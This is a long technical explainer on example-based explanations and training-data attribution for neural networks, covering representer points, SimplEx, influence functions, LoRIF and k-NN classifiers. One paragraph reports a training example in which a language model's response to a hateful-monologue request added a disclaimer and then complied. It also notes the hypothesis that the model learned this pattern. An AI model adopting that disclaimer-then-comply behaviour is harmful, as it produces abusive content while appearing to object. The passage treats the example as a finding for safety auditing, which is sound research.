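At a minimum, a tiny change to W no longer changes this quantity, so its gradient with respect to W is zero. (Any point with a zero gradient, called a stationary point, will do.) Let gᵢ be the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its output scores. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λW = 0,

which rearranges to

W = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ, where αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn).

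So the output weights are themselves a weighted sum of the training examples' activation vectors. Leaving out the constants b_c that the output layer adds, the query's scores are W h(q), and the score for species c is therefore

s_c(q) = Σᵢ α_{i,c} h(xᵢ) · h(q).

Each term is the representer value of one training example. It is large only if the example is similar to the query, as measured by the dot product, and has a large weight α. A positive value raises the score for species c and a negative one lowers it. Yeh and colleagues call the two kinds of example excitatory and inhibitory, respectively.

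For the usual classifier, which turns its scores into probabilities with softmax and trains on the cross-entropy loss, the weights are α_{i,c} = (y_{i,c} − p_c(xᵢ)) / (2λn). Here y_{i,c} is 1 if photograph xᵢ has the label c and 0 otherwise, and p_c(xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to c for that photograph. With 1,000 training photographs and λ = 0.001, 2λn = 2. If the network gives a photograph of a tree sparrow a 0.9 probability of being a tree sparrow, the photograph's weight for the tree sparrow score is 0.05. If it gives a photograph of a house sparrow a 0.3 probability of being a tree sparrow, the weight is −0.15. If both photographs have a dot product of 20 with the query, the first adds 1 to the query's tree sparrow score and the second subtracts 3.

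If the layer's activations are never negative, as with ReLU, the dot products aren't either, so only photographs labelled tree sparrow can raise the tree sparrow score. The excitatory examples will then share the predicted label even if the prediction is wrong. A training photograph that the network classifies correctly and with complete certainty has a weight of zero, so a perfect picture of a tree sparrow may not appear in the explanation while a blurred or mislabelled one does.

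This makes the weights useful for finding errors in the data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photos and had a simulated user check the images with the largest weights first. The user found as many wrong labels as with influence functions, the standard estimate of a training example's effect, and the corrected data gave a more accurate classifier. The method is also much faster. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.1 seconds per query after a single refit of about 7 seconds, while influence functions took 267 seconds per query.

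In another experiment, on photographs of animals, a network misclassified 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for all 12. They showed antelopes alongside other animals, such as a zebra or an elephant, and carried the other animal's label. Yeh and colleagues conclude that training on these labels made the network lower the antelope score for images of small antelopes next to something large. This diagnosis is plausible and more specific than any that could be drawn from a list of similar deer, but the real test would be to retrain the network without the four images. The same four images may also have kept appearing partly because representer values use the dot product, which tends to return the same long vectors for many queries.

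If training stops before the gradient reaches zero, the rearrangement gives W = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ + G/(2λ), where G is the remaining gradient. The sum over examples then misses part of every score. Dividing by 2λ magnifies the error, by a factor of 500 when λ is 0.001, so Yeh and colleagues recommend finishing with a precise optimiser, which only needs to adjust the output layer.

In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) compared the decomposition with their own method and found that the decomposition reproduced the networks' scores very badly. They measured the match using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative for anything worse than always guessing the average. R² was about −7 for a digit classifier and −66 million for a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. The penalties were 0.1 and 0.00001, so any leftover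 gradient would be multiplied by 5 in the digit network and by 50,000 in the cancer network, which is consistent with the cancer network's much worse result. However, Crabbé and colleagues also summed over only a sample of the training examples, and the theorem holds only for the sum over all of them. It's unclear how much of the failure each cause explains, so the result is stronger evidence against using the decomposition carelessly than against the decomposition itself.

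A larger λ reduces the magnification but may make the network less accurate. With a penalty of 0.1, the digit classifier was only 94% to 96% accurate, compared with over 99% without any penalty. Yeh and colleagues, however, say the penalty does not sacrifice accuracy. The digit classifier's penalty covered the whole network and was a hundred times stronger than the 0.001 they used on CIFAR-10, so milder settings may well reduce accuracy less.

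Many existing networks were trained without a suitable penalty, and retraining one could produce a network that behaves differently. Yeh and colleagues therefore keep the hidden layers and refit only the output layer, adding the penalty, so that it reproduces the original network's probabilities. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the actual probabilities and those rebuilt from the examples was almost 1. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

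Refitting replaces the label y with the original network's probability, so a training photograph's weight becomes proportional to the gap between that probability and the refitted one. A photograph gets a large weight if the refitted layer fails to match the original network's prediction for it. It isn't obvious why this gap should measure the photograph's importance to the original network.

Representer points divide a network's own score exactly if the network was suitably trained, and otherwise divide the score of a close copy that shares all its hidden layers. A survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), suggests that the method might count as intrinsic to the model rather than post-hoc, because it depends on a regularised last layer. The survey also points out that the method considers only the final layer's representation. The sum therefore leaves out the training photographs'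 effect on the earlier layers. Removing a photograph with a representer value of 3 would not necessarily lower the score by 3, since retraining would change all the other weights as well.

### SimplEx: rebuilding the query from chosen examples

The representer sum runs over every training example, and nothing in it ensures that the three a person sees account for most of the score. SimplEx, the method that Crabbé and colleagues proposed, looks for a few examples that together reproduce the query's activation vector. The user first chooses a set of examples, called the corpus. It may be a sample of the training set, but it can also come from elsewhere. For instance, a doctor might choose patients they know. SimplEx then finds the mixture

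ĥ = Σⱼ wⱼ h(xⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1,

that lies closest to h(q). It starts with equal weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the distance. An additional penalty can push all but the K largest weights to zero. The output is a list of examples with percentages.

The mixture can differ from a list of nearest neighbours. Suppose the query is at (2, 1) and the corpus contains G at (1.5, 1), J at (1.4, 1) and M at (4, 1). The two nearest neighbours, G and J, lie on the same side of the query, and their average is 0.55 away from it. A mixture of 80% G and 20% M reproduces the query exactly. The explanation includes M, the least similar of the three, because it lies on the opposite side of the query from G.

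SimplEx uses the last hidden layer because the scores are linear in that layer's activations, so mixing the vectors mixes the scores in the same proportions. If the tree sparrow score is 5 for G and −1 for M, the query's score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. The probabilities that the network computes from the scores do not mix in this way.

If no mixture of the corpus examples matches the query exactly, the remaining distance, r = ‖h(q) − ĥ‖, is called the corpus residual. The error in the output is at most r times the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a vector. A large residual is a sign that the corpus lacks the examples needed to represent this query, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as an account of it. The scores may still match, because the residual is a Euclidean distance and includes differences that the output layer ignores.

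Crabbé and colleagues tested how well the mixtures fit, using a corpus of 100 American patients for the prostate cancer network and one of 1,000 images for the digit classifier. For both networks, R² came close to 1 for the activation vectors and the scores, and stopped improving at about five examples. Averages of the k nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse as k grew past a small number, because they included irrelevant examples that SimplEx could give a weight of zero.

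Crabbé and colleagues also tested whether the residual could be used to flag patients unlike those in the corpus. They mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, and rebuilt each patient from an American corpus. Sorting by residual brought the British patients to the top more reliably than the same procedure with nearest-neighbour averages. The separation was imperfect, which they attribute to some Americans resembling British patients. They advise doctors to be more sceptical of predictions with a large residual. That is sensible, but the experiment shows that the residual detects unfamiliar kinds of patient, and predictions for them may still be right.

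Even when the residual is small, more than one mixture can explain the query. In the example above, a mixture of about 77% J and 23% M reproduces the query just as well as G and M do. The mixture is sure to be unique if no corpus vector is a weighted combination of the others, with positive or negative weights that sum to 1. In a layer with d units, at most d + 1 vectors can meet this condition. Both networks had 50 units in their last hidden layer, so neither the corpus of 100 nor the one of 1,000 could meet it.

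The choice of corpus can also reverse the impression the explanation gives. Crabbé and colleagues describe a British patient whom the network misclassified. In the American corpus, the patients who made up the mixture were very similar to him and the network had classified all of them correctly, so the prediction looked safe. In the British corpus, the network had misclassified the patient with the largest weight, which would have given a doctor reason to doubt the prediction. They consider this dependence on the corpus a strength, since the patient is British and the British cases are the relevant ones. That is a good argument if the doctor wants to know whether to trust the prediction. But the two results are awkward as explanations of the network, because the network, the patient and the prediction are the same in both and only the doctor's reference cases differ.

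SimplEx also reports which features of each corpus example matter for the match. It starts from a neutral input, such as a black image or an average patient, and gradually changes it into the corpus example, adding up how far each feature moves the activation vector in the query's direction. To check these scores, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in the corpus images and measured how much the residual grew. When they removed only a few pixels, the residual grew more than with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, a common method for scoring features by their effect on the output. With more pixels removed, the two methods performed about equally. The scores leave a viewer with less to guess about what two images have in common, but they mark features only in the corpus example, not in the query.

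SimplEx uses the network's own activation vectors and output layer instead of training a substitute. When the residual is zero, it reproduces the network's scores exactly. But the network never computed the mixture, and may not have been trained on the examples in it. "80% like G and 20% like M" describes where the query lies in the representation space, but not how the network put it there.

### EBE-DNN: a k-NN classifier on the network's layers

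*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) divides a prediction in the most direct way. Its method, EBE-DNN, runs a k-NN classifier with cosine similarity on the activation vectors of one layer, and outputs the result of the vote as its own prediction. It returns the k nearest training examples as the explanation. Each has a weight of 1/k and all other training examples have zero, so the weights account for the whole vote.

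Dong and colleagues tried this with three datasets on each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network at every layer but one, whatever the value of k. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it was more accurate at some layers. Middle layers gave the best results on both datasets. On the harder CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15, where the neighbours of one car came from several other classes. The choice of k mattered much less than the choice of layer, and they suggest k = 10 as a reasonable compromise. With k = 10, only 10 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 get any weight in a given prediction.

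That concentration is a result of the design, since the user sets k in advance. The experiment shows that using so few examples doesn't reduce accuracy much if the layer is well chosen. This is useful because a person can look through ten pictures.

However, accuracy is the wrong measure for an explanation of the network. It compares the vote with the correct label, whereas Yadav and Chaudhuri, like Kenny and Keane, compared their neighbours with the network's prediction. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different images. If the vote is more accurate than the network, the two must disagree on some images. Suppose the network gets 99.0% of the digits right and the vote gets 99.3%. Then, on at least 30 of the 10,000 test images, the ten examples support an answer that the network didn't give.

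This problem is worse at the middle layers, where the vote works best. A k-NN classifier on a middle layer ignores the later layers, but the network's prediction depends on them. The classifier finds its examples using what the network has computed by that layer, then applies a decision rule that the network doesn't use. Dodge's objection that neighbours attribute to a classifier a structure it doesn't have fully applies here. EBE-DNN explains its own predictions perfectly, but those predictions come from the k-NN classifier rather than the original network.

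Dong and colleagues nonetheless use the examples to interpret the network. At layer 14, the ten neighbours of a blue car were mostly cars seen from the front, and six were blue. They infer that colour contributes to the classification but matters less than structure. A count of blue cars can't establish this, because the network might have matched the photographs on something else they share. A better test would be to recolour the car in the query image and check whether the network's score changes.

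A developer could avoid the worst confusion by showing the ten examples only when their vote matches the network's answer. When it doesn't, the disagreement would be worth reporting, because most of the query's nearest training examples don't support the network's answer.

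## Similarity of gradients and training influence

All the methods so far compare what a network computes for two inputs. Another option is to compare how the network would change if it trained on each one. Two photographs then count as neighbours if training on them would move the network's parameters in the same direction.

Let θ be the list of all the parameters, meaning the weights and the added constants. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z, which is an input together with a label. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label. The loss gradient g(z) = ∇_θ ℓ(z, θ) lists how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. One step of size η on a training photograph x changes them by −η g(x), which changes the loss on the query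 q by about

ℓ(q, θ − η g(x)) − ℓ(q, θ) ≈ −η g(q) · g(x).

The gradient dot product, g(q) · g(x), estimates how much one more training step on x would improve the prediction for q. If it is negative, the step would make the prediction worse. The gradient cosine is the cosine similarity of the two gradients.

Computing a gradient requires a label, but the query's true label is usually unknown. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses the network's predicted label instead. A high score then means x supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

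### From one training step to retraining

The influence function estimates what would have happened if x had counted for more or less throughout training. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) explains the reasoning behind it.

Training minimises the average loss over n examples, so at the minimum the gradient of that average is zero. Now give x a little extra weight ε. The gradient at the old parameters becomes ε g(x), and the minimum moves. How far it moves depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the parameters shift by Δθ, the gradient changes by about H Δθ. At the new minimum the two changes cancel:

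ε g(x) + H Δθ = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ g(x).

The loss on the query then changes by g(q) · Δθ. Dividing that by −ε gives the influence of x on q:

I(q, x) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x).

Removing x altogether means setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that the loss on the query would rise by I(q, x)/n.

Influence differs from the gradient dot product only by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, the other training examples hold the parameters in place, so one example can hardly move them. In flat directions, one example can move them a long way. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore shrinks the gradient's components in steep directions and stretches those in flat ones. Suppose there are two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.2). A photograph with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the query, and one with gradient (0, 1)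 has a dot product of 0.2. Their influences are 1/10 = 0.1 and 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the ranking reverses.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training reached it. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. In practice, people add a constant to the diagonal of H, called damping, to make it invertible. H is also very large, with a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Approximations avoid writing it out, but Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) report in *DualView* that explaining a single query can still take hours. Like Koh and Liang, they saved time by computing influence for the output layer alone. This leaves out the effect of x on the earlier layers, as representer points do.

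### Errors times activations

For the output layer, a short calculation ties gradient similarity to the neighbourhoods of the earlier sections. The layer computes the scores W h(x) + b and turns them into probabilities with softmax. Let e(x) be the prediction error, the list of predicted probabilities minus the list of correct answers, which has a 1 for the label and a 0 for every other species. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score for species c is exactly e_c(x). The weight W_{c,i} affects that score by multiplying activation hᵢ(x), so the derivative with respect to the weight is e_c(x) hᵢ(x). The dot product of two gradients multiplies matching entries and adds them up:

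g(q) · g(x) = Σ_c Σᵢ e_c(q) hᵢ(q) e_c(x) hᵢ(x) = (e(q) · e(x)) (h(q) · h(x)).

The gradient dot product is the dot product of the two activation vectors, multiplied by a number that compares the errors on the training example and the query. Including the constants b would add 1 to the dot product of the activations. Representer values have a similar form but use only the training example's error.

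Suppose a network distinguishes only tree sparrows from house sparrows. The query's activations are (2, 1), and the network gives "tree sparrow" a probability of 0.9. With the predicted class as the label, the query's error is (0.9 − 1, 0.1 − 0) = (−0.1, 0.1).

| Training photograph | Activations | Probability of tree sparrow | Error | e(q) · e(x) | h(q) · h(x) | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
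|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tree sparrow | (2.4, 1) | 0.95 | (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.01 | 5.8 | 0.058 | **0.998** |
| Blurred tree sparrow | (1.2, 2) | 0.2 | (−0.8, 0.8) | 0.16 | 4.4 | **0.704** | 0.844 |
| House sparrow | (1.5, 2) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | −0.06 | 5.0 | −0.300 | −0.894 |

The error is always negative for a photograph's own label and positive for the other one. The errors of two photographs therefore point in the same direction if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. The dot product of two activation vectors can't be negative after a ReLU, so the labels alone decide the sign of the score. This means the house sparrow can't count as support for "tree sparrow", however close it is to the query.

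With more than two species, a shared label still can't give a negative score. Different labels usually do, but not always. Suppose the query is labelled tree sparrow, and the network gives it 0.4 for tree sparrow, 0.25 for house sparrow and 0.35 for dunnock, another small brown bird. A training photograph of a house sparrow gets 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for the same three species. The dot product of the errors is then 0 − 0.225 + 0.315 = 0.09, which is positive because the network gives dunnock too much probability in both photographs.

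The formula for gradient similarity includes the label, so agreement between the top example's label and the query's predicted label is largely built in, as it is with twin systems.

The same calculation works further down the network. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient for the weights of any linear layer is the layer's input activation times the gradient at its output. For two examples, each such layer therefore adds a product of two similarities to the total similarity of their gradients. One is the similarity of the activations entering the layer, and the other is the similarity of how the loss responds to the layer's output. Using the gradient over the whole network means the user doesn't have to choose a layer. But the sizes of the gradients then determine how much each layer counts, and this weighting may not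 suit an explanation.

### Why the same outliers keep returning

In the table, the blurred tree sparrow scores 12 times as high as the typical one, although its activations are less similar to the query's. The blurred sparrow's large error multiplies its score for every query, as it does with representer values.

Influence functions have the same problem. Barshan and colleagues explain it geometrically by writing the influence of x on q as the product of the length of g(q), the length of H⁻¹ g(x), and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The length of H⁻¹ g(x) does not depend on q, so if it is very large, x will have a strong influence, helpful or harmful, on almost any query.

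Barshan and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by collecting the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. The network gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.51. A simple digit classifier with no hidden layers gave the labels of the single most helpful images an average probability of only 0.17, so it misclassified many of them.

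Their remedy, relative influence, limits how much the rest of the model may change. Suppose reweighting an example may move the parameters by a distance of at most δ. Which example could then change the query's loss the most? An example with a large effect on the parameters may only be reweighted slightly, by at most δ / ‖H⁻¹ g(x)‖, so its score becomes

I(q, x) / ‖H⁻¹ g(x)‖.

A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss instead and divides by √I(x, x). Both versions amount to taking a cosine. The four gradient scores then form a simple grid:

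| | Length of the training gradient counts | Length divided out |
|---|---|---|
| No curvature | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
| With inverse Hessian | Influence | Relative influence |

The first version of relative influence produced CIFAR-10 lists containing 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. The results also looked more sensible. One network classified surnames by language and correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training names, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", were Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. The names with the highest relative influence included "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov", which share the query's ending. For a red truck that the image network labelled a car, relative influence returned red cars of a similar shape.

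Few of these examples are still among the query's nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. In the CIFAR-10 network, the overlap was only 2.6% to 5.6%, and for raw influence it was about 1%.

Barshan and colleagues argue that showing users misclassified outliers, and the same ones for many queries, may undermine their trust. This is an argument about plausibility, but if a prediction really depends heavily on one mislabelled photograph, the user has good reason to trust it less. When they retrained the digit classifier without the top example, the query's loss changed slightly more if the example had been chosen by raw influence than by relative influence. A photograph chosen by relative influence therefore shouldn't be captioned "this example affected the prediction most". Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want to see both lists, and they leave the question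 of which list helps which users to a future user study.

### Searching the training data of a language model

A language model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Every text therefore has a gradient, and the same scores apply, but they are hard to compute at scale. Even for GPT2-small, a 2019 model whose 124 million parameters are tiny by current standards, the full gradients for a training set of 232,585 passages would contain about 29 trillion numbers. Recomputing the gradients avoids storing them, but *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 20 hours for 487 queries with EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the inverse Hessian.

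LoRIF, their own method, compresses the gradients once and then searches the compressed versions. It has three main steps:

1. Multiply each layer's gradient, which is a matrix, by fixed random matrices on both sides. This shrinks it while roughly preserving dot products. One GPT2-small layer has a gradient of 3,072 × 768, or 2.4 million numbers. Shrinking each side by a factor of four leaves 768 × 192, or 147,456.
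2. Approximate the smaller matrix by the product of one column and one row, and store only those two. For this layer, that takes 768 + 192 = 960 numbers.
3. Replace the Hessian with GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is one training example's compressed gradient and λ is the damping. Store only the strongest directions of G.

The third step divides each direction's part of the dot product by λ + σ², where σ² is the total squared length of the training gradients along that direction. Directions that many training examples share therefore get little weight, and unusual ones get more.

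The second step relies on the error-times-activation form of the gradient. A text's gradient is a sum of such products, one per token, and these products tend to resemble each other. The approximation is still rough. In GPT2-small and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B, one column and one row captured only 30% to 39% of the squared size of the matrices. Li and colleagues accept this loss because it allows a larger projection in the first step, which improved the results more than extra columns and rows did.

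For OLMo-3-7B and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, the smallest LoRIF index took up 81 GiB and answered 1,000 queries in 36 seconds. LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the projected gradients in full, needed 1,639 GiB and 782 seconds but gave slightly better results. Building either index took about 68 hours. The largest test used Apertus-70B and 3.8 million examples. The searches for both models covered only the fine-tuning data, so they could not find influential examples in the much larger pretraining corpus.

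In one published example, the query was a problem about groups of matrices. LoRIF's top result was a problem about a matrix and its transpose, while LoGRA returned a polite refusal to reveal Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password. For a query asking for a Python function to check a sequence, LoRIF returned another programming exercise and LoGRA returned a puzzle about people sitting around a table. LoRIF's matches can also be loose. For a query asking for a sentence about a riverside pub, it returned a short poem about a lighthouse.

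To go beyond selected cases, Li and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the top result for 1,000 queries per model. The scale ran from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly the same task).

| Model | Method | Average relevance | Rated 1 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 3.04 | 17.8% | 39.1% |
| | LoGRA | 2.49 | 31.7% | 25.2% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 2.91 | 16.0% | 33.3% |
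| | LoGRA | 2.24 | 41.3% | 18.8% |

LoRIF did better on both models, but an average rating of about 3 means only "same broad topic". No people rated the results, so it is unknown whether a reader would find them useful. Li and colleagues also caution that the ratings measure how related the texts are, not whether one influenced the model's response to the other.

Some training examples may influence a prediction even though they look unrelated to it. Li and colleagues searched for examples that both gradient methods ranked first for many queries but that a search by representation missed. One was a request for a hateful monologue, disguised as fiction, with a response that added a disclaimer and then complied. It ranked first for queries about the effects of verbal abuse and about a negligence case, among others. They tentatively suggest that the model learned from it to add a disclaimer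 and then answer anyway. If they are right, finding such an example would be valuable in a safety audit, because a search by topic would miss it. But Barshan and colleagues found that outliers also ranked first for many different queries, and LoRIF does not divide out the length of the training gradient. Replacing the response with a refusal and retraining the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

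### Gradients, representations and shared words

RepSim, the search by representation in that comparison, ranks texts by the cosine similarity of their last token's activation vector in the final layer to the query's. On OLMo-3-7B its results had an average relevance of 2.83, better than LoGRA's and not far below LoRIF's. Li and colleagues then trained the model for one more step on each method's top results and measured how much more probable the query's response became. RepSim scored 0.14 on this test, LoGRA 0.55 and LoRIF 0.99. They conclude that texts can look related without affecting the model's behaviour. This is reasonable, but the test favours gradient methods, because the effect of one training step is almost exactly what a gradient dot product estimates. RepSim also did very badly at predicting the results of full retraining on GPT2-small, which is stronger evidence against it.

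A much simpler alternative is BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ignores the model and scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test on an older benchmark, in which each method searches 6,708 examples for the training texts that support a fact. With a small Llama model, BM25 placed 86% of the supporting texts in its top 50, RepSim 45% and the best gradient method 17%. With a small Pythia model, the figures were 78%, 12% and 23%. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 falls behind on *DATE-LM*'s own benchmark, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict.

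Yu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which they could vary one thing at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned each fact only from that fact's documents. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced its success to almost zero. RepSim did poorly throughout, and BM25 did well, partly because the function names were unique.

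Part of the cause is the error factor, 1 − p, which also favours outliers. The gradient of −log p equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). If the model has learned a fact well and gives the token that states it a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. When the gradients are averaged over the whole document, those of unrelated words then outweigh it. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient instead, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with misleading documents, the gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents with neither change, 30% with the top ten tokens alone, 35% with log-odds alone and 100% with both.

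Dropping the factor also means that the score no longer estimates the effect of another training step, which is small for a token the model already predicts. But the score may be a better guide to where the model learned the fact. On a separate benchmark of real facts, removing the documents that log-odds ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy more than removing those that the usual loss ranked highest.

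The training text that most influences a factual answer may not state the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) summarises earlier work in which influential examples supported an answer without stating it, by shaping the model's predictions about a certain kind of relation or name. A gradient method could therefore score low on a fact-finding benchmark even if it estimates influence well. The paper also describes a less successful attempt to trace toxic output to its sources. Common function words and stray tokens in harmless text raised the scores of whole documents, and removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%.

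Different kinds of search also rank the same data very differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher, a test where guessing is right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. The only pair of different kinds to exceed 65% was word overlap and embeddings.

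Gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other's results well on this test, even though the correlation between their full rankings was close to zero on average. This suggests that the two orders matched for some queries and were reversed for others, because Schoenegger and Roth fitted a formula with a single weight for each query, which can do little except keep or reverse the first method's order. They instead interpret the result as agreement about individual pairs of texts without agreement about the whole list.

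They also read some of the retrieved texts. BM25 often matched texts because they repeated the same prompt template. The gradient and representation methods tended to group texts by the kind of response they called for. For instance, some neighbourhoods under these methods included both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

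## Classifiers that decide by comparing an input with stored examples

Most of the methods so far explain a network that predicts without using stored photographs, so someone has to argue that the photographs shown reflect what the network did. A developer can avoid that argument by using a classifier that bases its decision on the stored photographs. Suppose a k-NN vote outputs "tree sparrow" because 14 of the 20 nearest training photographs have that label and the other six are labeled "house sparrow". Showing all 20 then reveals a real step of the computation. A viewer can check the count and work out what would change the result. If five of the 14 had been labeled "house sparrow", the vote would have gone 11 to 9 the other way. Dodge's objection doesn't apply, because this classifier decides by comparing cases.

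The argument applies only to the vote. The encoder, the layers that turn a photograph into an activation vector, determines which photographs lie close together, and it is as opaque as before. If it groups birds by the feeder they sit on, the viewer sees the photographs that determined the label but doesn't learn that the encoder grouped them by feeder.

Faithfulness also depends on how many of the voting examples a person sees. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) point out that if a classifier consults n training examples and the explanation shows m of them, the explanation is fully faithful only when m = n. They add that a large n overloads the reader, while a small n may reduce accuracy. When the few nearest examples disagree with the full vote, they suggest showing the nearest ones that carry the winning label. This avoids a confusing display but hides the examples with other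 labels. The reader would see five tree sparrows whether the vote was 11 to 9 or 20 to 0.

### Replacing the output layer with a vote

The simplest classifier of this kind keeps a trained network's encoder and discards its output layer. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) replaced the output layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a vote among the 20 training images most similar to the query. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between the images' 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer. The table compares the accuracy of the network and the vote, in percent.

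| Test images | ResNet-50 | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 76.13 | 74.77 |
| The same photographs with improved labels | 83.04 | 82.05 |
| Artworks, cartoons and other renditions | 36.17 | 36.18 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 |
| Photographs altered to fool classifiers (DAmageNet) | 5.93 | 7.59 |
| Photographs with an adversarial patch | 55.04 | 59.30 |
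| CUB, photographs of 200 bird species | 85.83 | 85.46 |

On ordinary photographs, the vote is about one percentage point less accurate than ResNet-50's own output. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that it is more accurate on all four sets of unusual images, though on the renditions the difference is only 0.01 points. The largest gain is on the adversarial patches, which are patterns pasted into a photograph to make ResNet-50 classify it as a toaster. The experiment included no patch designed to change the vote's result, so some of the gain may exist only because the patches target ResNet-50's own output.

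The bird result in the table uses an encoder trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. With the ImageNet encoder, the same vote among the same stored birds was only 54.72% accurate. Changing the encoder moved accuracy by 31 points, while replacing the output layer with a vote moved it by less than half a point. Accuracy on birds therefore depends mostly on the encoder, and the vote does not explain how the encoder distinguishes them.

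Su and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. Their wrapper box averages the vectors of a text's tokens in the layer before the output, then passes the average to a simple classifier, of which they tried three main kinds. k-NN gives the text the most common label among the nearest training texts. A decision tree sorts the text by a series of yes-or-no rules and gives it the most common label among the training texts in the same leaf. L-means groups the training texts into two or three clusters and gives the text the label of the closest cluster centre.

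With three fine-tuned language models and two tasks, k-NN changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 points. Precision and recall changed more when DeBERTa was used for one of the tasks, detecting toxic statements. Precision, the share of flagged statements that were toxic, rose by 5.0 points from 70.5%, while recall, the share of toxic statements that were flagged, fell by 5.6 points from 73.9%. L-means was nearly as accurate as k-NN in most cases, but it is a poor basis for explaining a single prediction. A cluster centre is not a text, so the reader would see the cluster's most typical texts, which would be the same for every query that falls into that cluster.

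Su and colleagues also tested whether the voters could help someone contest a decision. For each test text, they looked for a set of training texts whose removal would change the prediction. With k-NN they always found one, with a median size of 211 texts for toxicity and 78 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A method based on influence functions, applied to a linear classifier on the same features, found such a set for 27% of the toxicity texts and 0.4% of the sentence pairs.

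The perfect score for k-NN is unsurprising, because removing enough examples with the winning label must eventually make another label win. The encoder had also been fine-tuned on the removed texts and stayed unchanged after their removal, so the result shows how the vote would have gone without them, but not what a model that had never seen them would predict. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limit and state that the examples explain the wrapper box, not the original network.

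### Asking every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, addressed the opacity of the encoder by running a neighbour search at each of its layers. If the network is right to answer "tree sparrow", they reasoned, the query should have tree sparrows around it throughout the computation. Their method, DkNN, counts the neighbours that disagree:

1. Find the k training images closest to the query at every layer, by cosine similarity.
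2. For each possible label j, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This is the nonconformity α(q, j).
3. Do the same for a calibration set, labelled images that played no part in training, using each image's correct label.
4. Compute p_j(q), the share of calibration images with a nonconformity of at least α(q, j).
5. Predict the label with the largest p_j(q).

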